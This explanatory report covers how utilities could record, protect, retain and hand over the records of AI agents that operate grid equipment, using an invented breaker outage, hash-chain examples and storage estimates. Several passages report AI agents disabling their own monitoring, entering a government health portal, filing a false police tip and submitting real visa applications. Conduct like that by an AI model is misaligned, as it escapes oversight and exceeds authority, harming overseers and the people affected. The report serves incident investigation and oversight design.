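| Check whether a run meets the conditions for an exact rerun | Works, but does not perform the rerun |
| Replace a model response and run the software again | Experimental |
| Replace a tool result | Experimental; changes the new record but not what the agent receives |
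| Abort a run that the recorder cannot seal | Planned |

For CB-14, NovaFabric could therefore preserve the old reading and help investigators examine how the scaffolding handled it. It could not yet run the central test, in which the model receives 0.99 instead of 0.94.

A September evaluation of an earlier release, also titled *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), found that playback made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but that only two of ten tool-using runs finished. The software stored the model's responses but still sent tool calls to live systems. The October release can supply recorded results for some tools, and it stops if the rerun differs from the record. Tools that could change something do not run live unless the user allows it. Nobody has repeated the September tests on the new version.

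A utility would need to review two of NovaFabric's defaults. For some kinds of tool, NovaFabric keeps only a digital fingerprint of the data, which cannot be played back, unless the user selects a more detailed recording level. The agent also keeps working if the recorder fails, and the capsule records the gap. That makes sense for an office assistant, but an agent that can open breakers should lose that ability while its recorder is down, provided the control room can manage without it.

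### When the model is no longer available

Developers withdraw hosted models as newer ones replace them. Investigators can still read and play back a withdrawn model's stored outputs, but they can no longer rerun the model or test it on a changed input. A utility could keep its logs for the six months that the EU AI Act requires and still be unable to rerun the model because the developer withdrew it in the fifth month.

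Reruns on a successor model can't show how often the original model would have made the mistake. If the new model opens CB-14 in none of 50 reruns, the utility learns only that the upgrade may have removed the fault. A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same, so reruns a year later may test a different model without anyone noticing.

Utilities can reduce the problem by rerunning a serious incident within days and storing every result. For models that control equipment, they can ask in the contract for notice of withdrawal and for continued access while an investigation is open. They can also run a fixed set of test cases, including some with old readings, on each version while it is in service. The results would show how that version generally handled such data, even if the incident came to light after the version was withdrawn.

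A utility that uses an open-weight model can keep the weights, so it does not depend on the developer. It also has to keep the software that ran the model and a record of the hardware, since *Same Request, Different Answer* shows how much the output can depend on the serving software.

### When the plant cannot be rerun

Investigators cannot black out a district again to see what a different command would have done, but they can answer some questions with a replay. To find out whether the agent would have opened CB-14 if it had an up-to-date reading, they can feed it recorded data and stop the replay when it requests the command. If the agent does something new in the rerun, such as opening CB-15, the recorded voltages from after 14:07 no longer apply, and investigators need a simulator to supply the readings that would have followed.

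A grid simulator would start from the breaker positions, loads, generator output and relay settings in the plant snapshot. For water, a program such as the US Environmental Protection Agency's EPANET can calculate flows, pressures and chemical concentrations in a pipe network. Investigators should first simulate the event as it happened. If the simulated voltages do not match those in the SCADA archive and the disturbance recorders, investigators have little reason to trust the simulator's predictions for a different command.

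Simulation is already part of blackout investigations. After the 2003 blackout, the US-Canadian task force used it to show that the grid was still in a reliable state at 15:05, which ruled out earlier electrical conditions as direct causes.

Tests that include agents are less mature. Canale and Soulis could restore their simulated shop exactly because its whole state is a small set of data and every action has a fixed result. A model of a real grid contains estimated loads and imperfect measurements, so investigators should repeat the simulation with a range of plausible values. Operators and other agents would also have reacted differently to a different command. A simulator can show that leaving CB-14 closed would have kept the voltage within limits, but not what the operator on shift would have done in the next ten minutes.

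## Protecting, keeping and handing over the records

A replay of the CB-14 decision can't be more reliable than the stored context it starts from. If someone changed the reading's measurement time from 13:52 to 14:07 after the outage, the replay would make the command look like a correct response to a current reading. The companies involved therefore have to protect the records from alteration. They also have to keep them until somebody notices the problem, and then hand them to investigators.

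### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent should not have write access to its own log, though it needs write access to some other systems to do its job. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring they worked under, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. An agent could also damage its log by accident, for example by deleting old traces when an engineer asks it to free up disk space.

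Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, argue that software should treat a model the way an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted party whose actions it has to check. They examined four popular open-source agents, all general-purpose assistants rather than control-room software. In all four, including one whose developers had made security a main goal, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who took over the text processing might therefore be able to change files, including logs.

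Darinor's practitioner's guide *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) points out that the scaffolding is still the best place to capture the records. The records should be stored somewhere else, though. A utility could keep them on a separate server and give the scaffolding an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. The engineers who maintain the agent shouldn't be able to delete entries either, since an investigation may concern their own mistakes.

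A one-way connection, like the one in the ethical black box for robots, offers more protection because the agent's side can only send data. But the recorder can't confirm that an entry arrived, so the scaffolding should number the entries so that a lost one leaves a visible gap.

Telling the agent to leave its log alone does not replace these controls. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

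CISA also published a Logging Reference Architecture for federal agencies in August 2026. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use it as a benchmark. CISA wants organisations to protect logging systems as "a security-critical capability", because an intruder who controls them can hide an attack and corrupt the evidence. One of its checklists covers whether an organisation can detect that its logging has degraded, which FirstEnergy could not do when its alarm log stopped in 2003.

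### Detecting later edits with a hash chain

Access controls reduce the chance that someone will alter a record. A hash chain helps investigators find out whether someone did. A hash function turns a record of any length into a number of limited length, called its hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and changing the record almost always changes the hash. In a chain, each hash also depends on the one before it:

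h(n) = H(h(n−1), record n)

H is the hash function, h(n) is the hash stored with record n, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, whose output has up to 78 digits. The table uses a toy function that can be worked out by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new record and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 0.

| Record | Number | Original hash | Hash if someone edits record 1 |
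|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads node 7, measured at 13:52 | 1352 (edited to 1407) | 0 × 7 + 1352 = 1352, so 352 | 0 × 7 + 1407 = 1407, so 407 |
| 2. Agent sends cmd-20419 to open CB-14 | 20419 | 352 × 7 + 20419 = 22883, so 883 | 407 × 7 + 20419 = 23268, so 268 |
| 3. SCADA accepts the command at 14:07 | 1407 | 883 × 7 + 1407 = 7588, so 588 | 268 × 7 + 1407 = 3283, so 283 |

Suppose that after the outage someone changes the time in record 1 to 14:07, so that the reading looks current. If they change nothing else, the stored hash of 352 no longer matches the record. If they also recalculate all three hashes, the log is consistent again but ends in 283 instead of 588. If the utility had sent 588 to another organisation at 14:08, the mismatch would reveal the change.

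The protection depends on keeping a copy of the latest hash outside the utility, because anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also rewrite the chain. The regional grid coordinator or a regulator could hold the copies. A hash from a function like SHA-256 does not disclose the records behind it, so the utility would not have to share any network details. If the utility sends the latest hash every hour, an intruder has up to an hour to alter a new record without creating a mismatch.

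The toy function is far too weak for real use, because a forger could get back to 588 by changing the time in record 3 from 14:07 to 17:12. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to make such a substitution infeasible. Hash functions can become less secure as attacks improve, so a utility that keeps records for years should note which function it used and be ready to protect the archive again with a newer one.

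A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the recorder had been down when the agent read node 7, the log would start with the command, and its two hashes would be 419 and 340. Both are valid, so the chain would pass every check even though the most important record was missing. Regular entries confirming that the recorder is running and comparisons of totals would help. If SCADA received 212 commands from agent-02 in a day and the trace contains 211, the trace is missing one.

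A chain also cannot correct false data. If the scaffolding had originally recorded the wrong measurement time, 14:07, the chain would protect that wrong time. Investigators would have to compare the entry with the SCADA archive to find the error.

The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies in a readiness checklist whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their records or only say that they had found no evidence of tampering. A chain with outside copies can provide that proof for changes made after each copy, but a utility still has to rely on its access controls for anything earlier.

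### How long to keep records

Several rules and commercial defaults could determine how long an agent's records last, but most were designed for other kinds of data.

US federal agencies follow *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), or M-26-14, a memorandum that the White House budget office (OMB) issued on 22 May 2026 to revise an approach from 2021. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), OMB found that keeping vast amounts of log data "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now set priorities according to risk. The federal baseline is six months of searchable logs and one year of retrievable logs.

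The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. CISA's proposed 2024 rule to implement the Act would also make them preserve relevant data, such as log entries and forensic images, for at least two years after their last required report. The rule was still a proposal on 1 October 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026).

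Model developers set their own retention periods. OpenAI's published default is 30 days for customers who connect their software to its models, as Darinor notes, and zero for those with a zero-retention agreement.

| Source of the period | Data covered | Period | Effect on a utility's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Logs of high-risk systems | At least six months | Binding from December 2027 if the agent is high-risk |
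| US federal baseline (M-26-14) | Federal agencies' logs | Searchable for six months, retrievable for a year | A benchmark only |
| NERC PRC-002-5 and PRC-028-1 | Data from grid recorders | 10 and 20 days | Covers the equipment, not the agent's trace |
| NERC CIP-007 | Security logs from the most critical systems | At least 90 days where feasible | Covers the agent's logins |
| NERC compliance evidence | Proof that a company followed a standard | Usually three years | May contain nothing about an incident |
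| CIRCIA proposal | Data on a reported cyber incident | At least two years after the last report | None until CISA issues a final rule |
| OpenAI's default | Inputs and outputs on OpenAI's servers | 30 days, or zero by agreement | Limits what OpenAI can supply later |

None of the American rules in the table requires a utility to keep an agent's full trace before an incident. CIRCIA's two-year retention duty would start only once a company had reason to believe an incident had occurred, and the company might already have deleted the trace by then.

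#### How long incidents went unnoticed in 2026

OpenAI took 54 days to notice that one of its agents had got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Evidence could have been lost between OpenAI's discovery and the government learning of the breach. If the portal's owner had kept access logs for 60 days, the relevant entries would still have existed when OpenAI found the breach but would have been gone by the time the government heard. A utility could lose evidence in the same way if a supplier discovered a fault first and reported it late.

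In July, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other coverage report that the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Another Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website in May and August, instead of filling in a practice form. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) states that Anthropic disclosed this in October, at least four months after the first applications.

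With a default retention period of 30 days, the original records in the Medicare and police cases would have been gone before anyone noticed a problem, and those for the May visa applications long before the public disclosure. Ninety days would have been enough for the Medicare and police cases. Six months would have covered all three, but possibly with only a few weeks to spare for the visa applications.

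These are only three cases, and all involve AI developers' own agents rather than a utility's. They also exclude incidents that nobody has found, so typical delays could be longer. Automatic monitoring will miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

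Six months is therefore a weak minimum for an agent that can operate equipment. A year is more reasonable, and would also give investigators the longer history they need to find out whether the agent had acted on old readings before the incident.

The cost objection that persuaded OMB is weaker for a single agent. If each stored trace is 400 kilobytes, an agent that runs every minute produces about 210 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive. A telecom agent that watches thousands of mobile sites could produce far more, and its operator might have to keep records of routine runs for less time than records of runs that changed something.

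#### Where to store them

CISA's architecture separates data that must be immediately searchable, data that can move to cheaper storage as long as staff can retrieve it, and data that nobody may alter because it could become evidence. A utility could keep recent traces searchable, move older ones to cheaper storage, and keep an unalterable copy of the trace from every run in which an agent operated equipment.

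CISA also warns against using a security team's log-search platform as the only long-term store for records. Such platforms often process data as it arrives, and anything they remove is lost. AI-written summaries of logs can also leave things out. CISA classes these summaries as derived data and tells agencies to preserve the link to the original record so that someone can check or challenge them.

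### Evidence in the October 2026 guidance

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices for incidents with what the US government now calls "super intelligence" agents. Practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. The agencies list it under incident response, along with practice 6, to mitigate and shut down undesired activity.

A utility operator who sees an agent opening breakers has to stop it immediately, but doing so may erase whatever the agent held in temporary memory. Taking a snapshot before each command limits the loss. Staff can then copy the agent's instructions and stored memory before anyone restarts it, record who made the copy and when, and work only on duplicates.

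*Incident Response Preparation AI Systems*, a set of slides on NIST's website, recommends starting with the functions a business depends on and working out which records each would need. An electricity company following this approach would give an agent authorized to operate breakers much higher priority than one that drafts letters.

The October guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. The NSA (2026) went further in a press release, saying that the agencies strongly encourage all organisations using such systems to adopt the practices. The guidance also covers near misses, which the EU AI Act's reporting rule does not.

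Its definition of an incident still leaves out much of what could go wrong in a control room. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, for example by manipulating physical equipment in unauthorised ways. The CB-14 agent had permission to open the breaker, so its mistake would probably not count. Actions that result from an attacker's planted instructions count as instructed, so the agencies would not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident either. A utility that adopts practice 5 should apply it to any agent action that may have affected supply, whether or not the agent exceeded its authority.

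The agencies also advise organisations to work with independent external auditors and evaluators, partly for technical reasons. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies caution against relying on such monitoring alone.

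### A preservation hold across three companies

A preservation hold is an instruction to stop routine deletion of records that may be relevant to an incident. When the incident involves an AI agent, the hold usually has to go to at least three companies.

| Company | Records it is likely to hold | How they could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | SCADA archive, recorder data, approvals, the agent's permissions | Recorders overwrite data after days |
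| Software supplier | Agent traces, instructions, scaffolding code and change history | An update replaces the version, or old logs expire |
| Model developer | Inputs and outputs, original reasoning, exact model version | Automatic deletion, or withdrawal of the model |

Sidhu and colleagues also recommend preserving organisational records, such as design changes, risk assessments and the approval process for decisions. These records may be held by a department that does not know about the incident.

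The utility should start the hold because it sees the outage most directly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises organisations to decide in advance which team is responsible for an AI incident. That team needs authority to stop deletion without waiting for a meeting. Its hold notice should identify the agent's account, the period, and the runs and commands involved. For CB-14, a useful period would begin well before 13:52, to include the last reading that arrived on time.

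The supplier then stops deleting its own records and copies the current version before installing any update. It also passes the notice to the model developer, since the utility may have no contract with that company. The notice should include the request identifiers that the developer's servers return with each response. Without them, the developer may have trouble finding one control room's requests among millions. Each company should confirm what it has preserved and send a hash of the copy so that investigators can later check that nobody has changed it.

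In US civil litigation, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records that it possesses or controls, which can include records it has a right to obtain from a supplier. A supplier outside the dispute generally has no such duty until it receives a subpoena, unless a contract creates one. The purchasing contract should therefore require both the supplier and the model developer to act on a legal hold (an instruction to preserve records) within a fixed time, such as 24 hours.

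Courts can order a developer to stop deleting data, as one did in 2025 in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI. OpenAI said at the time, in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, that the order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements because the company does not store their data.

Timing also limits how much a hold on the developer's records can help. It is useful after an obvious outage, but the developer may have deleted its copy by the time anyone notices a less obvious error. The utility would then have to rely on the copies that it or its supplier keeps.

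### What investigators can demand

Officials generally have clearer powers to obtain records from a utility than from its suppliers. NERC can demand data from companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid, and a state commission can order the utilities it regulates to answer questions, as New York's did with its AI inventory. Model developers do not normally belong to either group. In the EU, authorities can request a high-risk system's logs from its provider, but only the logs under the provider's control. The NTSB, which takes custody of aircraft recorders, has no comparable role after an ordinary power cut.

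Incident reports are a poor substitute for access to the records. Ampyx Cyber reports that GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations in July 2026 and attributed 19 to energy, two of which require incident reports. One of the two, NERC's standard CIP-008, produced sixteen reports in its first four years, and none concerned an incident serious enough to meet NERC's definition of reportable. An agent's mistake that involved no intruder would be even less likely to reach a regulator this way.

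Energy companies have also told GAO that overlapping rules often make them report the same cyber incident to several agencies on different timetables. Companies can already submit their CIP-008 reports on the Department of Energy's form, which is a small precedent for a simpler system. A separate report for AI agents would make the overlap worse, so it would be better to add a few fields to the existing forms, including where the agent's records are and who has placed a hold on them.

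In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for this. Prompt disclosure would shorten delays like the one in Australia, but a developer could tell the government about an incident without handing over the records.

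Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill in November would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). To be useful to utilities, such a board would need to be able to require a supplier and a model developer to produce records after an accident with no attacker, because a board limited to cyberattacks would have no reason to examine CB-14.

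### Privacy, secrecy and liability

Investigators need broad access to the records, but the records can harm people and networks if they spread. An agent's context may include a customer's address or a note that someone at home depends on medical equipment. Sidhu and colleagues warn that replacing names with codes does not fully protect people, because attackers can sometimes still identify them.

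A utility can limit the risk by storing personal details separately and putting only a hash of them in the chain. When the retention period ends, it can delete the details and still verify the rest of the log. It should mix a random value into each of these hashes, because otherwise someone could guess a phone number and check whether its hash matched.

Operators have a privacy interest too. Approval logs show how quickly each person accepts the agent's proposals, and a manager could use them to rank staff. Operators who expected this might find the logging unpleasant to work under and wait a few seconds before each click, which would make the records less useful. Cockpit recordings have special protection for similar reasons. A utility could agree with its staff to use individual approval times only to investigate incidents.

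Utilities have a stronger case than most businesses for keeping their records secret, because a trace can contain details of their networks. Patrick Miller of Ampyx Cyber thinks NERC's rules on protecting grid information may conflict with duties to report, because the details that make a report useful may be the ones a company has to protect. He adds that some companies disclose only what they must partly because they worry about where the information will end up.

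This is a good argument against publishing traces, but a weak one against letting vetted investigators read them on the utility's premises or on a secure system. Wijk and colleagues read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI in a similar way. The public report can then use extracts, which an auditor with access to the original can check for accuracy.

Fear of liability is harder to deal with because it affects what companies write down. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, lawmakers discussed how to hold AI developers liable for harm their agents cause, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Lawyers already plan for lawsuits. Morgan Lewis' *Keys to Success in Cyber Incident Response in 2026* (2026) recommends that companies responding to an incident "preserve privilege where possible", meaning that they keep their communications with lawyers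 confidential.

Legal privilege can cover an analysis that a lawyer commissions after an outage, but it generally does not cover logs that a system produces in the ordinary course of business. Investigators could therefore obtain the CB-14 trace but not the company's best explanation of it, and they would have to repeat the analysis. This is another reason to require detailed automatic records, which do not depend on a company's willingness to explain what happened.

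CIRCIA partly addresses this problem by exempting reports to CISA from public-records requests and barring lawsuits against a company solely for submitting one. The underlying logs do not get the same protection, so people harmed by an outage can still seek them in court. This is a fair balance for agent records too, because it encourages companies to report without depriving injured people of evidence.

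A company may still face less trouble for never making a record than for losing one. US courts can penalise a party that deliberately destroys electronic evidence it should have preserved, but that power does not help if the recorder was never on. A regulator could remove this advantage by treating any missing required record as a violation, whatever the cause.

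## A minimum set of records, tested on one outage

A regulator can penalise a utility for a missing record only if a rule requires that record. The EU AI Act will require high-risk agents to log events, but it specifies almost nothing about what the logs must contain. Two lists published in 2026 are more specific.

### Two published lists

One list comes from guidance on managing agents, published in July 2026 by an international group of AI safety experts that had met in Singapore in May. One of its ten principles, auditability, requires that authorised people be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions. The other list comes from *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), which surveys agents that run computer networks and cloud services and sets out a minimum audit record for them.

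| Item | Singapore auditability principle | Minimum audit record of Bilal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, with arguments and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against alteration | Yes | Yes |
| Information the agent retrieved | Yes, including its influence on the decision | Identifiers and sources only |
| Full input to the model | Yes | No |
| Reasoning, including rejected plans | Yes | No |
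| Rules in force and checks the action passed | No | Yes |
| Proposed change next to the executed one | No | Yes |
| Person who approved the action | No | No |
| Model version | No | No |
| Condition of the physical plant | No | No |

The most important item missing from the survey's list is the full input. An identifier shows which database entry the agent retrieved, but if the entry has changed since then, investigators can't recover what the model read. The Singapore list would preserve that input and the model's reasoning, but investigators could not tell which safety checks the command had passed.

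Both sources deal with approval elsewhere. The Singapore guidance has separate principles on identity and human oversight. Bilal and colleagues propose a wider set of record formats, one of which contains the approver's role, the decision and the material they reviewed. A role is too vague for an investigation because several people on a shift may have the same one. Bilal and colleagues also want operators' acceptances, changes, refusals, overrides and emergency bypasses logged separately. Another of their formats gives each piece of evidence a "freshness timestamp", which would show whether a reading was old.

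Leaving the plant's state out of the records makes more sense for a cloud service, where saved configurations describe much of the system. On a power grid, the flow on a line can double in half an hour without anyone changing a setting.

Both lists are expert proposals. Bilal and colleagues closely examined 28 works on language models in operations and found only 13 operational systems, none of which demonstrated broad control without people. So there is little experience with the agents for which these records matter most.

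### The proposed minimum

The two lists can be combined, with additions for physical equipment. An agent's own log also needs something to check it against. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the agent writes one record while three separate programs capture its tool traffic, shell commands and file changes. After the session, another program scores how well the two versions match. A utility can similarly check the agent's log against SCADA's log of the commands it received.

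In the last column of the table, "law" means an existing or adopted rule requires at least part of the record for some utilities. "Source" means a published work recommends it, and "inference" means the need follows from how investigators work, although neither list includes it.

| Record | Fields | Trigger | Holder | Investigator's question | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Model, instructions, scaffolding, tools, settings | Every run and every change | Supplier | Which agent was running? | Source: Ezell and colleagues |
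| Context | Everything the model could read, with the source and measurement time of each reading | Every model output | Supplier, with a copy at the utility | What information did the agent have, and how old was it? | Source: Pustozerova and colleagues |
| Reasoning | Original text, or the summary and encrypted copy | Every model output | Supplier and model developer | Which explanations are worth testing? | Source: Singapore guidance |
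| Actions | Tool calls with arguments, results, times and command identifiers | Every call, including blocked ones | Supplier, with SCADA's log at the utility | What did the agent try to do? | Law: EU event logs for high-risk agents. Source: both lists, for most fields |
| Checks | Version of the rule, values tested, result | Before every command | Utility | Why did the safeguards allow the command? | Source: Bilal and colleagues |
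| Permission | Person, proposal, exact screen, decision and times, or the standing permission | Every proposal and every change of permission | Utility | Who allowed it, and on what information? | Source: *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. Inference: exact screen |
| Plant snapshot | Equipment positions and measurements, with times | Before every command | Utility | What condition was the plant in? | Inference |
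| Equipment records | Breaker operations, alarms, waveforms | Continuously or at a disturbance | Utility | What did the equipment do, and in what order? | Law: NERC standards, at selected points on the high-voltage grid |
| Recorder status | Entry numbers, regular "running" entries, hashes | Every minute, with a hash sent out every hour | Utility and an outside body | Is anything missing or altered? | Source: both lists, for tamper evidence. Inference: "running" entries |

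The law covers only two of the nine rows, and only in part. A utility outside the high-risk category and below NERC's voltage threshold might not be legally required to keep any of these records in this form.

The context row, which looks the most expensive to store, may cost less than expected because much of an agent's input is the same from one run to the next. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest recording only a version number for outside data that doesn't change, and storing a full copy if the data has no version number or the agent can edit it. A utility could therefore store its switching manual once and refer to it by version, provided it keeps every version.

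Some experimental evidence supports keeping a small, well-chosen set of records. Zhu and Pu tested what language models could diagnose from incomplete traces. One version of each trace kept only four of seven groups of fields: the identity of each component, the choice it made, the source of its data, and the expected and actual results. With this version, the five models found the origin of the fault in 86.1% to 100% of cases, compared with 40.3% to 100% with the full trace. Extra detail about later events sometimes led a model to choose the wrong step. Removing the components' identities as well reduced accuracy to between 5.6% and 61.8%.

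The researchers could know which fields would matter because all of those traces contained the same general type of planted fault. A utility can't know that in advance, which is a reason to keep more than four groups and let investigators filter them later.

### Matching the records to the agent's authority

An agent that only advises needs fewer records. The utility should keep the versions, the context, the agent's tool calls, the recorder's status and the advice exactly as the operator saw it. The SCADA archive can replace plant snapshots, and the agent's reasoning is useful but optional. The link most likely to be missing is between the advice and the operator's action. When an operator follows a recommendation and types in the command, SCADA records it as the operator's own. Investigators then have to match the advice to the command by time, unless the advice has an identifier that the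 command can carry.

Once an agent can send a command after approval, the utility needs all nine records. Bilal and colleagues would add a plan for reversing the change and a period of observing the result. For a breaker, this could mean recording who will close it again, at what line flow, and how long the operator will watch afterwards.

When an agent acts alone, the standing permission replaces the individual approval. Nobody looks at each action as it happens, so Bilal and colleagues call for scheduled audits of repeated actions. The utility should also take a second plant snapshot after each command.

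An agent's authority can differ from one action to the next, so the scaffolding can choose which set of records to keep based on the tool the agent calls.

### An invented outage

In this invented case, two similar 110-kilovolt lines supply a town and share its load equally. Each can carry 100 megawatts, and a protective relay disconnects a line that carries more than 110 megawatts for 90 seconds. A crew is waiting to work on Line 1. An agent works out when Line 2 can carry the whole load and proposes opening breaker CB-21 to take Line 1 out of service. An operator has to approve the command.

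| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:31:00 | The server that supplies the agent's data receives its last reading for Line 2, 30 megawatts. SCADA keeps receiving new ones. |
| 18:04:10 | The agent starts a run. |
| 18:04:12 | It reads Line 1: 60 megawatts, measured at 18:04:10. |
| 18:04:13 | It reads Line 2: 30 megawatts, measured at 17:31:00. The true flow is now 60. |
| 18:04:21 | It adds the two flows and proposes opening CB-21. |
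| 18:04:22 | An automatic check compares 90 megawatts with the 100-megawatt limit and passes the proposal. The operator's screen shows "Line 2 after switching: 90 MW. Limit: 100 MW." |
| 18:04:31 | The operator approves. |
| 18:04:32 | The scaffolding sends the command to SCADA. |
| 18:04:33 | CB-21 opens. The flow on Line 2 rises to 120 megawatts. |
| 18:04:35 | SCADA raises an overload alarm. |
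| 18:06:03 | The relay disconnects Line 2, and the town loses power. |

With all nine records, investigators could follow the error from start to finish. The context would contain the 30-megawatt reading and its time, and the plant snapshot would show 60 megawatts on the same line. They would see that the check tested the total but not the age of the readings, and the stored screen would show that the operator saw neither the two flows nor their times. They could then run replays with a fresh reading to test whether the agent would still have proposed the switch.

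The two readings also contradicted each other, because lines that share a load equally cannot carry 60 and 30 megawatts. Bilal and colleagues propose checking whether independent signals agree before an agent acts, and such a check would have stopped this command. They add that agreement doesn't prove the readings are right. If both readings had frozen at 17:31, they would have matched at 30 megawatts each, and the agent would have calculated a total of 60 megawatts.

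### Removing one record at a time

A record belongs in the minimum set if investigators who had only the other eight could find two different explanations that fit those records equally well, and the missing record would distinguish between the two.

| Missing record | One explanation | Another that fits the remaining records |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | A new model version introduced the error | Earlier versions would have made it too |
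| Context | The scaffolding removed the measurement time | The model received the time and did not use it |
| Reasoning | The model wrote that the flow was unlikely to have changed | The model wrote nothing about the reading's age |
| Actions | The data server returned the old reading | The scaffolding reused a result from an earlier request |
| Checks | The check ran and passed the wrong total | The check was switched off |
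| Permission | The screen hid the reading's age | The operator saw the age and approved anyway |
| Plant snapshot | Line 2 was already carrying 60 megawatts | It was carrying 30, and demand jumped just before the switch |
| Equipment records | The relay tripped Line 2 for overload | The hot line sagged into a tree and caused a short circuit |
| Recorder status | The records are complete | Someone deleted or changed an entry |

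Each pair calls for a different repair, sometimes by a different company. If the data server returned the old reading, the utility has to fix its server. If the scaffolding reused an earlier result, the fault is in the supplier's software, and every other utility that bought the agent may have the same problem. Without a record of the tool calls, the two companies could blame each other, and the context would fit both explanations because the model received the same number either way.

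The equipment records matter for a similar reason. If the agent's command overloaded the line, the relay could have disconnected it, or the line could have heated up and sagged into a tree. The waveform would distinguish a short circuit through a tree from an overload alone. If the line did touch a tree, the utility would also have to find out why nobody had cut the tree back.

Two of the nine records, the snapshot and the reasoning trace, are easier to replace in this outage. The SCADA archive could show that Line 2 was carrying 60 megawatts before the switch, if it had stored a value close enough to 18:04. The snapshot's main advantage is that it preserves all the equipment positions and flows together, which investigators would need to simulate what would have happened if CB-21 had stayed closed. The reasoning trace is less important because replays can test the old reading's effect without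 it.

Investigators would still know that the town had lost power, whichever record was missing. Zhu and Pu found the same difference between noticing a failure and locating its origin. They repeated their test with another kind of planted fault, in which one component accepted evidence it should have questioned. With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin in 92% of 25 faults. Without the content of the components' decisions, it found none of the origins, although it still detected whether a fault had occurred with 96.7% accuracy.

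An invented case with a known cause can show that a record is useful but not that the set is complete. Even all nine records would not explain why the server stopped receiving readings for Line 2 at 17:31. Investigators would need the server's own logs for that. The records would show that the operator approved after nine seconds and had 88 seconds between the alarm and the trip, but investigators would have to interview the operator to learn what happened in that time and whether closing CB-21 again was a realistic option.

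### How much storage it takes

An agent that makes a decision every five minutes makes 288 a day. Suppose each decision produces 140 kilobytes of text, or roughly 23,000 words, covering the context, reasoning, tool calls, checks and approval. A plant snapshot with 10,000 values, at 16 bytes per timestamped value, adds 160 kilobytes. The estimate cautiously includes a snapshot for every decision, even when the agent sends no command.

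| | One decision | One day | Six months (183 days) | 1,000 agents for six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 140 KB | 40 MB | 7.4 GB | 7.4 TB |
| Plant snapshots | 160 KB | 46 MB | 8.4 GB | 8.4 TB |
| Total | 300 KB | 86 MB | 15.8 GB | 15.8 TB |

Keeping the records for a year, with a second copy elsewhere, takes about 63 gigabytes per agent. At an assumed price of three cents per gigabyte a month, this storage costs about $1.90 a month for one agent and $1,900 for a thousand.

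The estimate depends on storing repeated text only once. Saving the agent's whole history again with every model call could take several times as much space for text. The figures also exclude waveforms from fault recorders, which belong to a separate system that some utilities already have to run.

### Whether small utilities can afford it

Storage is the cheapest part of keeping these records, and even ten times the estimate would cost less than $20 a month. A water company with a handful of staff could still object that it lacks the money or people for the rest. There is little evidence on the full cost, and Pustozerova and colleagues write that the trade-offs between forensic value, storage, processing and data protection still need to be studied in depth.

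Securing the records costs more because the company needs a separate server or service, individual accounts, software updates, and someone outside the company to hold the hashes. Utilities whose staff still share one login would first have to set up basic access control. Most of these costs are about the same for one agent as for twenty, and a small utility has fewer customers to share them.

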